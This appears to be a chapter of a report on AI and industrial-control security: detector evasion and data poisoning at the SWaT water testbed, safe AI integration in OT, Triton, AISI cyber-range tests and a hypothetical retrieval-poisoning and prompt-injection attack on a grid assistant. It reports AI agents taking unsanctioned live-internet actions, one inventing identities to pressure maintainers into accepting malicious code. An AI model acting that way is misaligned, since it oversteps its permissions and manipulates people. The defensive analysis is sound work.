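Erba (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied attackers who control only some of the sensors. The first kind of attacker knows the detector and can test false readings against it, adjusting them until they no longer trigger it. The second kind doesn't know the detector but has learned how the plant normally behaves, and trains a neural network to make suspicious readings look normal. The same false readings worked against several types of detector,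 and the attacks also ran in real time on an industrial testbed. The attacks lower recall because the reconstruction error no longer crosses the threshold, even though the harm to the plant continues.

An attacker can also poison the training data by manipulating the plant while engineers record its "normal" behaviour, so the detector learns to accept the manipulation. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) uses SWaT to study detectors trained on contaminated data.

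High recall on the SWaT recording is therefore evidence about careless attackers and perhaps about equipment faults, which don't hide either.

### Using the laws of physics

Engineers can instead write down how the plant must behave. The level in a tank, for instance, depends on how much water flows in and out:

change in level per second = (inflow − outflow) / floor area.

Suppose a tank with a floor area of 1.5 m² takes in 2.7 m³ an hour while its outlet pump is off. The level must rise by 0.5 mm a second. If an attacker freezes the reported level at 700 mm, as in the overflow attack, the reading is 30 mm too low after one minute and 360 mm too low after 12. This check would raise an alarm within a minute, even if the sensor reading varies by a few millimetres. The operator can also tell from the alarm that the level and the flow disagree, so one of a few instruments must be wrong.

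The approach takes more work. Fung and colleagues consider it best suited to systems that closely follow physical laws, such as robots and power grids, and say that it requires a thorough understanding of the process. A membrane that slowly clogs, for example, is much harder to describe than a tank. Detectors can also use rules, such as "this pump never runs when that valve is closed". Software can now find some of these rules automatically. *SRLR* (2025), for example, recovers a controller's logic as formulas. But rules often require software to sort continuous readings into categories such as "low" and "high". According to Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*, researchers at RWTH Aachen University name this sorting as one reason why industrial detectors do worse in practice than vendors promise.

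Physical checks don't stop a well-placed attacker either. If the attacker also makes the flow meter report zero, a constant level matches the formula's prediction. Checking more relations helps, because the attacker would also have to falsify the position of the tank's inlet valve, and perhaps the reading from a second level sensor on a separate cable. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) recommends watching network traffic as well as physical readings, since an attack may show up in only one of them.

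The two approaches work well together. Physical checks are better where engineers can write a reliable equation, because their alarms are easy to understand. A learned detector can cover relations that nobody has written down, but its alarms need closer checking before anyone acts on them.

### Does the explanation name the right sensor?

An alarm covering 51 signals leaves the operator with a lot of searching. Showing which signal the detector predicted worst could narrow the search. Kravchik and Shabtai had reported that the few worst-predicted signals included the right one in eight out of ten SWaT attacks, but Fung and colleagues found much poorer results over a larger set. Among the manipulations that their convolutional network detected, the worst-predicted signal was the manipulated one only 39% of the time. For two other types of network, the figures were 30% and 24%. In 28–34% of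 cases, the manipulated signal was not even among the ten worst-predicted.

The main problem is timing. In the first seconds of an attack, the 50-second window still contains mostly normal data. After a couple of minutes the disturbance has spread, and pumps and valves reacting correctly to a false reading look as suspicious as the false reading itself. Explanation methods from other fields of machine learning did no better at the moment of the alarm. One of them improved greatly when Fung and colleagues gave it a window that began exactly when the attack did, but an operator doesn't know when an attack began. Combining several methods gave the best results, but small manipulations and false on/off signals from valves and pumps remained hard to trace.

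The survey suggests how accurate such a list would have to be. Fung and colleagues asked the seven participants to rate sample lists from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful):

| Signals shown | Chance that the right one is missing | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1.57 |
| 5 | 30% | 2.57 |
| 5 | 10% | 4.14 |
| All 34 | 0% | 2.43 |

On SWaT, simply ranking one network's errors performs about as well as the first row, and the best combination of methods performs about as well as the second. So the participants rated the simple ranking below a list of everything, and the best combination only slightly above that list.

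*System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) proposes leaving detection to a numerical model and using a language model only to interpret the evidence for the operator. This separation is sensible because a mistake by the language model can't suppress an alarm. But if the evidence points to the wrong sensor or pump, the language model may give the operator a clear and convincing but wrong explanation.

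### From the testbed to a working plant

SWaT has real water, pumps and controllers, so a false reading has physical consequences that a simulation might leave out. Its operators know exactly when each attack began and what it changed, and they can repeat it. Few waterworks would allow such attacks on equipment that supplies a town. iTrust has also invited outside teams to attack the plant, and it recorded four days of such an exercise in August 2019, which gave researchers attacks that the testbed's own staff had not designed.

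Seven days of normal operation cannot include a change of season, a year of wear or many repairs. Goh and colleagues started with empty tanks, and the plant took five to six hours to settle. iTrust later published a version of the normal data without the first half hour, when the plant was draining a tank, because draining counts as maintenance rather than normal operation. Working plants drain tanks too, so their detectors would have to handle it. During a long run in December 2023, staff kept one flow at zero in the connected water-distribution testbed to avoid triggering a faulty sensor. Such faults are routine in old plants and a likely source of false alarms.

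The recording also can't show how often a particular plant will be attacked, or how skilled the attacker will be. Plant owners can measure the false-alarm rate by running a detector on copies of their own readings for several months, including periods of maintenance and bad weather, before operators have to respond to its alarms. This is safe as long as the detector cannot send commands to the plant. To estimate recall, they would still need attacks, which they could stage on a testbed or add to the copied data.

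## Predictive maintenance in an industrial plant: where AI may be connected

Predictive maintenance uses a model to estimate when a machine will need repair, so that a plant can replace a worn part before it breaks. A wrong estimate rarely hurts anyone straight away. But the model needs data from operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes, and an attacker may be able to reach the OT through the connection that carries this data. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises on how to connect AI to OT and includes a fictional maintenance system for an industrial generator.

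### The generator

The fictional owner loses money when the generator fails and wants an AI system to detect potential failures 30 days ahead. The system needs past sensor readings and maintenance records. The owner's targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% higher overall equipment effectiveness, a standard measure of how productively a plant uses its machines.

The owner also sets some conditions. The system must protect the data and log every access or change. Data collection may not push the network above 80% of its capacity, presumably so that control messages still get through. False alarms must be rare, and every alarm must give enough context for someone to act on it.

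CISA wants owners to consider, before choosing AI, whether an established technology would do. For a generator, that might mean replacing bearings after a fixed number of running hours, or setting off an alarm when vibration passes a limit.

The only risk in the fictional assessment is that the plant replaces equipment too early. A missed failure would usually be worse. Protective equipment should still stop the generator before anyone is hurt, but the plant would lose power without warning. The damage could also be greater if the owner had cut back on inspections because the model seemed reliable. The agencies warn elsewhere about relying too much on AI, so the omission looks like an oversight.

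The owner would also find it hard to tell whether the system had met its targets. Suppose the generator fails once every two years on average. Without any AI, the chance of no failure in two years is e⁻¹, or about 37%, so an owner with one generator could easily mistake luck for a good model. Records from many similar generators would make this judgement more reliable.

### Levels of a plant

Engineers often describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels from the machinery up to the head office. The third column of the table below gives examples for a generator.

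| Level | Contents | At the generator | AI uses listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Vibration sensors, fuel valve | Source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | Speed controller | Small pre-trained models, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operators' screens and alarms | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Historian, a database of past readings | Predictive maintenance, advice to operators |
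| 4–5 | Business networks | Work orders, budgets, spare parts | Language models and AI agents for planning, analysis of exported data |

Mistakes generally do harm faster at the lower levels. A bad command at Level 1 can move a valve immediately, while a bad forecast at Level 4 disrupts next month's schedule.

CISA and its partners put predictive maintenance at Level 3, close to the historian. But they also prefer designs that send data out of the OT network to the AI. One of those partners, the US signals-intelligence agency NSA (2025), recommends a separate AI system "where appropriate". The generator's model could therefore run at Level 3 or outside OT. At Level 3 it can work without an internet connection, but somebody has to bring new versions of the model and its software into the OT network. Outside OT, the vendor can update it freely, but an attacker can reach it more easily. A delay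 of a few minutes doesn't matter for a forecast 30 days ahead, so running the model outside OT seems better.

### Data out, advice back

With the model outside, the process could work like this:

1. The sensors send readings to the controller, and the historian stores them.
2. A program inside the OT network selects what the model needs and copies it to a staging server, where staff can audit what leaves.
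3. A one-way link carries the copy to the business network.
4. The model estimates that a bearing will fail in about 30 days.
5. A maintenance planner enters this in the plant's ordinary change process as a proposal.
6. An engineer checks the bearing, for example with a handheld vibration meter, and approves or rejects the proposal.
7. If the engineer approves, operators stop the generator with their usual controls and technicians replace the bearing.

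A data diode is the strictest kind of one-way link. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at the OT end and only a light detector at the other. An attacker who takes over the AI server can't send anything back through the fibre because the server's end has no transmitter. A firewall can also restrict traffic to one direction, but an attacker may find a flaw in its software, or a technician may misconfigure it. The agencies recommend one-way transfer wherever data has to cross into business networks.

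With a diode, the sender gets no acknowledgement, so it can't resend a lost message. If the sender numbers its messages, the receiver can at least detect the gaps and avoid treating missing vibration readings as a sign of a healthy machine.

Step 2 also limits what the model can detect. A vibration sensor that takes 10,000 readings a second, at two bytes each, produces

10,000 × 2 × 86,400 ≈ 1.7 billion bytes a day.

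Sending the strength of the vibration at 20 frequencies once a minute takes only about 115,000 bytes a day, at four bytes per value. But if a new kind of fault shows up only at other frequencies, the data sent to the model will contain no sign of it.

One-way transfer doesn't keep the data secret. CISA and its partners warn that network diagrams and control logic remain valuable to attackers for years, and that a model trained on process readings may retain traces of those readings. A predictive maintenance model can use a generator's vibration history without the more sensitive diagram of its shutdown logic.

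The diode also does not protect against bad advice. An attacker who controls the AI server could recommend shutting down a healthy generator, but step 6 guards against this as long as the engineer takes an independent measurement. The attacker could also suppress a warning about a failing generator, leaving the engineer with no proposal to check. The plant therefore still needs its ordinary inspections and vibration alarms.

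### Control by people, and a way back

The agencies want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, because an AI system may be too slow for a control task and problems can grow before operators notice them. If an AI system changes control logic, the agencies recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or other points at which a person can intervene.

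Human approval adds little burden for the generator because there are weeks to decide. It would be much less useful for a function that needs an answer in two seconds, as the crews of the 737 MAX and the Patriot batteries found. That is a good reason to keep AI out of such functions or to put simple automatic limits around it, as on the X-62A.

Owners should also set thresholds for returning to a system without AI. CISA and its partners give no figures, because the right thresholds depend on the plant. The generator's owner might return to replacing parts after a set number of running hours if a tenth of the sensor data is missing for a day, or if the generator fails without a warning. This works only if the old schedule is up to date, the spare parts are in stock and the technicians can still judge a bearing's condition themselves. The agencies mention the loss of manual skills as a risk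 and recommend training staff to check AI output with their own senses as well as instruments.

One suggestion for monitoring the maintenance model is statistical process control, a long-established way of finding outliers. Suppose the model's daily estimates of a bearing's remaining life have varied around 200 days with a standard deviation of 15. A common rule flags any estimate more than three standard deviations away, here below 155 days or above 245. An estimate of 30 days would be flagged. It could mean that the model is broken or that the bearing is about to fail, which is what the owner bought the system to detect. The owner should therefore send an engineer to check the generator rather than discard flagged estimates automatically.

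CISA and its partners also want logs that record the AI's inputs, outputs and their times under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. If the fuel valve closed unexpectedly, an investigator could then tell whether an operator, a conventional program or the AI had sent the command. With a shared account, the log would show only that the command came from an account with permission.

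### What to ask the vendor

An owner may acquire AI without deciding to, because some OT devices come with built-in AI, which may require an internet connection, and a supplier might add such a feature to the generator's controller in an update. The agencies therefore want contracts that require vendors to disclose their AI features, where the models run, and the software's components. Vendors should also tell customers when they discover signs that the AI can produce improper advice or take inappropriate action. This goes beyond the usual notices about security flaws, because a model can produce dangerous advice without any flaw that an attacker could exploit.

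Contracts should also say when the operator can switch off AI features, and leave that control with the operator. Otherwise the owner may have to run a generator with a feature nobody trusts or not run it at all. Owners should ask whether the product can work on site or without continuous access to the vendor's cloud. If the controller needs the cloud to regulate speed, cutting that connection during an attack could stop the generator.

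Small plants may have trouble getting such terms. A large power company can make them a condition of purchase, but a town waterworks buying one pump has little bargaining power. The agencies don't discuss this problem, although their advice on disclosure depends on buyers being able to get these terms.

### Language models and explanations

CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. These models can generate plausible but false information, and developers usually build some randomness into their answers. Attackers may also use prompt injection to manipulate them. The agencies expect these models to be used mainly at Levels 4 and 5, sometimes with data exported from OT.

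A language model could reasonably summarise ten years of the generator's maintenance notes or draft the work order for a new bearing. It shouldn't decide whether the generator can keep running after a vibration alarm. The boundary is less clear if an engineer asks whether next week's inspection can wait, because postponing it is a safety decision if the inspection is the only way to find a crack. The owner would have to decide in advance which inspections the model may not help to postpone.

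The agencies encourage operators to ask for documentation of how an AI system reached its output and to explore interpretable models where possible, but they call it "an open question" whether explainability tools would be adequate for OT. The water-testbed experiments support their doubt, since the best-known methods often failed to identify the manipulated sensor.

A perfect explanation is less important for a maintenance model than for most other models. If the model identifies the bearing and the vibration frequency that led to the warning, an engineer has weeks to check the warning by measuring the bearing.

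### Why the shutdown system is separate

Many hazardous plants have a safety instrumented system, which brings the process to a safe state when a pressure, temperature or other measurement passes its limit. It has its own sensors, controllers and valves, so a fault in the ordinary control system doesn't disable the protection. In a 2017 attack, intruders reached this last layer of protection.

Attackers got into the safety system's engineering workstation at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware, later named Triton, that could reprogram the plant's safety controllers. The security firm FireEye described the attack in *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"* (2017). Some controllers detected an inconsistency and shut down the process, which led the owner to investigate. FireEye thought the attackers had probably triggered the shutdown by accident while preparing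 to cause physical damage.

In an indictment unsealed in 2022, the US Justice Department accused an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute of taking part in the attack. The indictment lists two emergency shutdowns. Nobody was hurt. The safety system failed safe, but the plant was also lucky that the attackers made a mistake before they were ready.

Triton didn't involve AI, but it matters for the generator because a vibration-protection system already collects the readings a maintenance model needs, so engineers may be tempted to connect the two. The protection system can safely send out copies of its readings through a one-way link. It should accept nothing back, including new alarm limits that the model predicts would be more efficient.

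IEC 62443, the main series of standards for industrial cybersecurity, gives a method for deciding where to put such boundaries. Engineers group equipment with similar security needs into zones and call the connections between them conduits. Equipment that performs safety functions belongs in a separate zone. If engineers can't separate it, they have to treat the whole zone as safety-related. Purdue levels describe what equipment does, so a speed controller and a shutdown controller may both be at Level 1, but they should still be in different zones. The generator's AI server would have its own zone or share one with business systems, and the one-way link would be its conduit.

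The standards also define security levels from 1 to 4, which are easy to confuse with safety integrity levels. A security level describes the threat that a zone must withstand. Level 1 covers people who break a rule by accident, and Level 4 covers skilled, well-funded attackers who specialise in industrial systems.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, gives the most direct guidance on safety functions that use AI. It classifies applications by how the AI relates to the safety function. At one end, the AI is part of the function and can make decisions automatically. At the other, engineers have separated the AI well enough that it cannot affect safety. Uses in between include diagnostics, tools for developing a safety function, and AI outside the function that affects it indirectly.

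The generator's adviser may belong in that last group, even with a perfect data diode. Suppose the generator's shutdown system fails once in every 100 times it has to act, and a dangerous fault occurs once in ten years. An accident would then happen about once in 1,000 years. If bad maintenance advice let parts wear until dangerous faults came every two years, the interval would fall to 200 years with the same shutdown system. Before calling the adviser "not safety-related", an owner needs to check whether bad advice could make dangerous faults more frequent.

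The technical report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first class with existing functional-safety standards. Those standards are not enough for the second class, but engineers can supply the missing evidence with other known methods. No adequate set of methods is known for the third. A small decision tree that engineers can review line by line might fall into the first class, while a large language model would very likely fall into the third.

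TR 5469 is a technical report and so contains no requirements, which means nobody can certify a product against it. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements, guidance and worked examples. CISA and its partners note that current AI standards mostly suit ordinary IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure.

### Attackers with AI

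AI has also made attackers more capable, and 2026 brought the first clear evidence of this for industrial systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

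In April 2026 no model had completed the Cooling Tower range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the other range, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. On Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so its failure is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed on Cooling Tower, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

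AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded on both, in six of ten attempts on the corporate network and three of ten on Cooling Tower. With so few attempts, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

A maintenance model that was right three times in ten would be worthless. For an attacker who can keep trying, it may be enough. Five independent attempts at 30% give a chance of

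1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

that at least one succeeds. In a real plant a failed attempt may raise an alarm, which makes the next one harder.

The ranges leave out most of that difficulty. They have no active defenders, and the model starts with access to the network and isn't penalised for setting off alerts. AISI therefore doesn't claim that these models could break into well-defended systems. But many plants run old equipment and have few security staff, so they may resemble the ranges more closely than well-defended systems do.

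In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Plants commonly keep control equipment for decades, so a design that is adequate against today's attackers has to remain adequate after many such doublings.

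Companies that run their own models can monitor users and block misuse, but they lose that control over open-weight models, which anyone can download. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. If that gap also held for Mythos Preview, announced in April, a comparable open model would appear between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

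A real intrusion in January 2026 had a milder outcome. An unknown attacker used commercial AI models against several Mexican government bodies and a water utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker seriously compromised the utility's office network. The AI then identified a server linking that network to industrial equipment and tried unsuccessfully to access it. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached the OT network. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a notice to water utilities, adds that nobody had explicitly told the AI to look for OT.

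Dragos sells industrial security services and its account is not an official investigation, but its conclusions are fairly restrained. It found no new techniques for attacking industrial equipment, and thinks the AI mainly saved the attacker time and effort. The server in Monterrey is the kind of link that a maintenance system creates when it passes data between a plant and its offices. A true one-way link would have left no login page through which to reach the equipment.

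The case also raises a problem for the security levels in IEC 62443, which are defined partly by the attacker's skills. A zone at Level 2 must resist attackers with general skills, and one at Level 3 must resist attackers who know industrial systems. According to Dragos, the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of OT, and the AI supplied what was missing. Owners who chose Level 2 because few criminals understand generators should probably reconsider that choice.

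An AI agent can also exceed its instructions when no attacker is involved. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times and found that in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software project into accepting malicious code, which a human maintainer refused. AISI's tests did not involve a plant, and an agent set a hacking challenge is more likely to attack something than one that schedules repairs. The results still support the advice against giving AI a standing connection into OT, because an agent could misuse that connection.

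### Voluntary advice and binding law

The nine agencies state that their joint guidance imposes no requirements, so an owner can ignore all of it unless a regulator, insurer or customer insists. The agencies also report no experiments or incident rates to show how much each measure helps, so the guidance's authority comes from their experience.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to faults, for instance with backups, and protect it against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial inputs. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

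The article also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after they go into use, which are a problem for predictive maintenance. If the plant replaces every bearing that the model flags, nobody finds out which ones would have lasted. A model that then learns from the maintenance records may treat each replacement as a correct prediction and flag even more healthy bearings. Technicians can reduce the problem by inspecting the removed bearings and recording their condition.

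Article 15, like the American guide for military AI, contains no minimum scores. What counts as "appropriate" will depend largely on technical standards, and the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties partly because those standards were late.

In critical infrastructure, the Act counts an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in road traffic, in important digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the text adopted in 2024, a safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The generator's advisory model is probably not a safety component as long as independent protection can stop the machine, but it would probably become one if the owner let it replace the vibration alarm. The petrochemical plant that Triton attacked is in none of the listed sectors, but the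 Act's separate rules for products such as pressure equipment might still cover an AI safety component there.

The Act's military exclusion covers AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A maintenance model built only for an air base's generators would be exempt, although it could fail in the same way as a civilian one.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. A plant that buys a high-risk system before the duties start can still write Article 15's requirements into the contract, which may be easier than getting the vendor to add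 them to a finished product.

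## An AI assistant in a power-grid control room: how failure spreads through a composite system

Operators in a power-grid control room watch how electricity flows across a region, approve maintenance and order switches opened or closed. A language model could quickly find much of the information they need in manuals, fault reports and suppliers' notices. Such an assistant can be dangerous even if it has no connection to the switches, because an operator may act on its bad advice. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI in critical infrastructure, describes how this might happen. The scenario is hypothetical, but the North American blackout of 2003 and the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, neither of which involved AI, show that some of its steps are realistic.

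### A hypothetical bad recommendation

In the scenario, a company that runs transmission lines buys an assistant to help with faults, maintenance planning and operating decisions. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that when an operator asks a question, the software searches a library for related passages and adds them to the model's input. The library contains engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on how the grid is connected, vendors' notices and internal procedures. An attacker compromises one of these sources. During a stressful shift, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and the operator accepts it because it seems to follow procedure.

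Thapa and colleagues don't specify the action, but a simple one could look like this. A city draws 900 megawatts (MW) through three identical lines, each of which can safely carry 500 MW. Line 1 is out for repair, so lines 2 and 3 carry 450 MW each. The attacker alters a note so that line 1 appears to be back in service. An operator asks whether a crew can take line 2 out for urgent work, and the assistant recommends going ahead because lines 1 and 3 appear able to share the load. Once line 2 is out, line 3 has to carry all 900 MW. Protective equipment disconnects it, and either the city loses its supply or the power shifts onto neighbouring lines and overloads them.

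| Component | What happens | Assumption that fails | Control that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document library | An attacker alters a note | The documents are as their authors wrote them | Signed documents, few people with permission to edit |
| Retrieval software | It selects the altered note | A relevant passage is also correct and current | Approved sources only, a warning when sources conflict |
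| Language model | It recommends opening line 2 | A conclusion that follows from the documents is safe | A separate calculation that uses live readings |
| Operator | The operator accepts | A person will notice bad advice | A second source on the screen, time to check it |
| Switching system | It opens line 2 | An authorised command is a safe one | A conventional program that blocks overloads |
| Other tools | They reuse the false status of line 1 | Each tool has its own information | A map of which tools share data |
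| Vendor and grid company | They argue about who must act | Somebody knows the cause and has authority | Logs, a rehearsed plan, a way to restore the old library |

The language model may have worked correctly here. Its advice followed from the relevant note it was given, so a more accurate model would give the same advice.

The attacker could also use prompt injection, for instance by hiding an instruction in a maintenance ticket to make the model omit line 1 from its answers. A filter for hidden instructions might catch this, but it would miss the false note, which contains only an ordinary statement about a line. Digital signatures reveal any change made after signing, but they don't help if the attacker has broken into the vendor's office and the vendor unknowingly signs a false notice.

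The separate calculation is probably the best of these controls, because it can use the current measured on line 1, which is zero whatever the documents contain. But if the calculation program takes the status of line 1 from the same note, it will approve the same mistake.

### What control rooms use today

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, has been piloting an assistant called Genie. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes CAISO's plans for it. Owners of power lines and power stations send CAISO many maintenance requests, and staff have to check each one because an error can cause problems in real time. Genie is meant to detect anomalies in requests, identify the parts of the grid they affect and recommend next steps based on procedures and similar past events. Operators make the final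 decision.

Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan rightly present retrieval as a way to reduce hallucinations, meaning facts that a model makes up, because it ties answers to material that people can check. But when an attacker has altered that material, citing it makes the wrong answer more convincing. The requests also come from outside companies, so CAISO cannot treat everything Genie reads as its own trusted text.

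CAISO and its supplier, OATI, were careful in other ways. OATI met more than 200 CAISO staff to learn how they work, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot*. Genie consists of several specialised agents, and Energy Central's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot* reports that developers were testing each individually. Such tests are necessary, but they don't show what happens when one agent passes a wrong result to the next.

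NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from a US national laboratory, describes eGridGPT, an assistant that works alongside a digital twin (a simulation of the actual grid). In the example above, a simulation fed with live readings would show line 3 overloading before anyone opened a switch. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, also expects machine learning to give operators recommendations at critical moments (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025).

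Most current uses are less ambitious. Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that AI helps utilities forecast demand and prioritise maintenance, and that uneven or unauditable outputs limit wider use. One expert told her that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This is one person's judgement, but if it is right, most utilities would have trouble finding the altered note after an accident like the one above.

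Few formal rules govern AI in grid operations. According to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), no state utility commission had issued guidance on it as of August 2026, and only Arizona's had opened a formal examination. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that New York has audited utilities' use of AI and sees a risk in their "growing dependency".

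The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory reliability standards for the grid. Its cybersecurity standards cover any system with access to the computers that matter to the bulk grid, whether or not the system uses AI. The owner must control access, manage changes and assess weaknesses. Mondaq notes that this may be difficult if a vendor updates the model often. It is also unclear whether a company would face the same penalties for a violation caused by an AI system as for one caused by an employee.

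In 2026 NERC joined SAFERai.power, an initiative led by the research institute EPRI that also includes grid operators, utilities and technology companies. EPRI plans to publish a risk framework, templates for documenting risks and an open-source assessment toolkit, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. NERC's president, Jim Robb, said it was critical to understand both the benefits and the risks, but his statement gives control-room managers little guidance on what to allow.

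The joint guidance from CISA and its partners is firmer because it advises against using language models for safety decisions in OT. In the example, the operator's decision depended entirely on the assistant's output about line 1. This weakens the argument a company could make that an advisory assistant complies because a person decides.

### The blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, failed without any visible sign. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) found that operators received no new alarms after 14:14 and took more than 90 minutes to suspect that the software had failed. In IT World Canada's timeline, the main alarm server failed at 14:41, and the backup that automatically took over failed at 14:54. FirstEnergy lost its first power line at 15:05 without the operators getting an alarm, and the lights in the control centre flickered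 at 15:42.

By then trees had put three high-voltage lines out of service, and the operators had done nothing because they didn't know the lines were out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The Register (2004) reports that the failure spread until 50 million people in eight states and Canada had lost power. Some estimates put the cost at $6 billion or more.

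Electricity Forum's *Software bug contributed to blackout* explains that a rare combination of events triggered a bug in the main system, and that the backup then failed because it couldn't handle the events that had piled up in the meantime. A backup protects well against a broken disk or power supply, but here the main server's problem carried over to it.

MISO, which coordinated reliability across the region, could also have noticed, because it had software to analyse the network. But an engineer there had turned off the software's automatic trigger to run a check by hand, then gone to lunch and forgotten to turn it back on. NERC says that if FirstEnergy's operators had known about the alarm failure, they could have warned MISO and neighbouring companies to watch more closely.

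Other things also went wrong, including FirstEnergy's failure to cut back the trees, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, lists the lack of information among the main causes. It criticises FirstEnergy for having no procedures to keep operators continually aware of whether their monitoring tools worked, and for not routinely using an effective contingency analysis, which calculates whether the grid could survive the loss of another line.

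One inexpensive remedy is a heartbeat, a test message that the alarm system sends every minute. A separate device sounds a buzzer if the message doesn't arrive. With a heartbeat, the operators could have learned of the failure at around 14:15, about 50 minutes before they lost the first line.

A language model can also fail silently. If the link to the ticket system breaks, the assistant may keep answering from yesterday's tickets, as fluently as before. A heartbeat signal would show only that the program is running. Operators would also need to see the time of the newest record behind each answer, and a separate program could regularly ask the assistant test questions and check its answers against live readings.

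### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software called Falcon, which runs on its customers' Windows computers and receives frequent updates over the internet. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC and crashed more than eight million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines.

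Withdrawing the update didn't repair computers that had already installed it, many of which kept crashing as they restarted. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) estimates that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days later.

CrowdStrike had a checker, the Content Validator, to stop bad updates from going out. The Hacker News (2024) traces the crash mainly to a mismatch between the 21 inputs the validator was built to expect and the 20 that the software on customers' computers supplied. The faulty update contained a rule that needed the 21st, so the customers' software tried to read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. The checker and the update were separate, but both relied on the same false assumption about the customers' software.

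Hospitals and airlines have little in common, and an analyst who studied either would probably not have predicted that both would fail on the same morning. A grid company's two control rooms could also fail together, even if they were in different cities and had separate power supplies and staff. If both installed updates to the same security software at the same time, one update could disable both.

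An AI model can create the same kind of dependence. Thapa and colleagues warn that several operators may use the same model, library or update channel, so that one upstream compromise affects them all. Such a compromise could also take longer to discover than the CrowdStrike fault, which visibly crashed computers, because an assistant can keep running while it gives bad advice.

Vendors can limit the damage from a faulty update by sending it to a few customers first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the 8.5 million computers that eventually crashed, the fault would have disabled 85,000. Staged release works less well against a poisoned model, which may behave normally until an operator asks about a particular substation.

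### What a shared cause does to redundancy

Suppose a grid company has two ways to catch an unsafe switching order, and each fails once in every 1,000 times that it has to work. If their failures are independent, both fail together with a probability of

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or once in a million. Now suppose that 10% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. The probability becomes

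(0.1 × 0.001) + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001,

or about once in 10,000. The first term is the shared failures and the second is the coincidences. The shared failures now account for more than 99% of the total, which has risen a hundredfold although neither channel has become less reliable.

The company could try to improve matters in several ways:

| Design | Chance that every channel fails |
|---|---|
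| Two independent channels | 1 in 1,000,000 |
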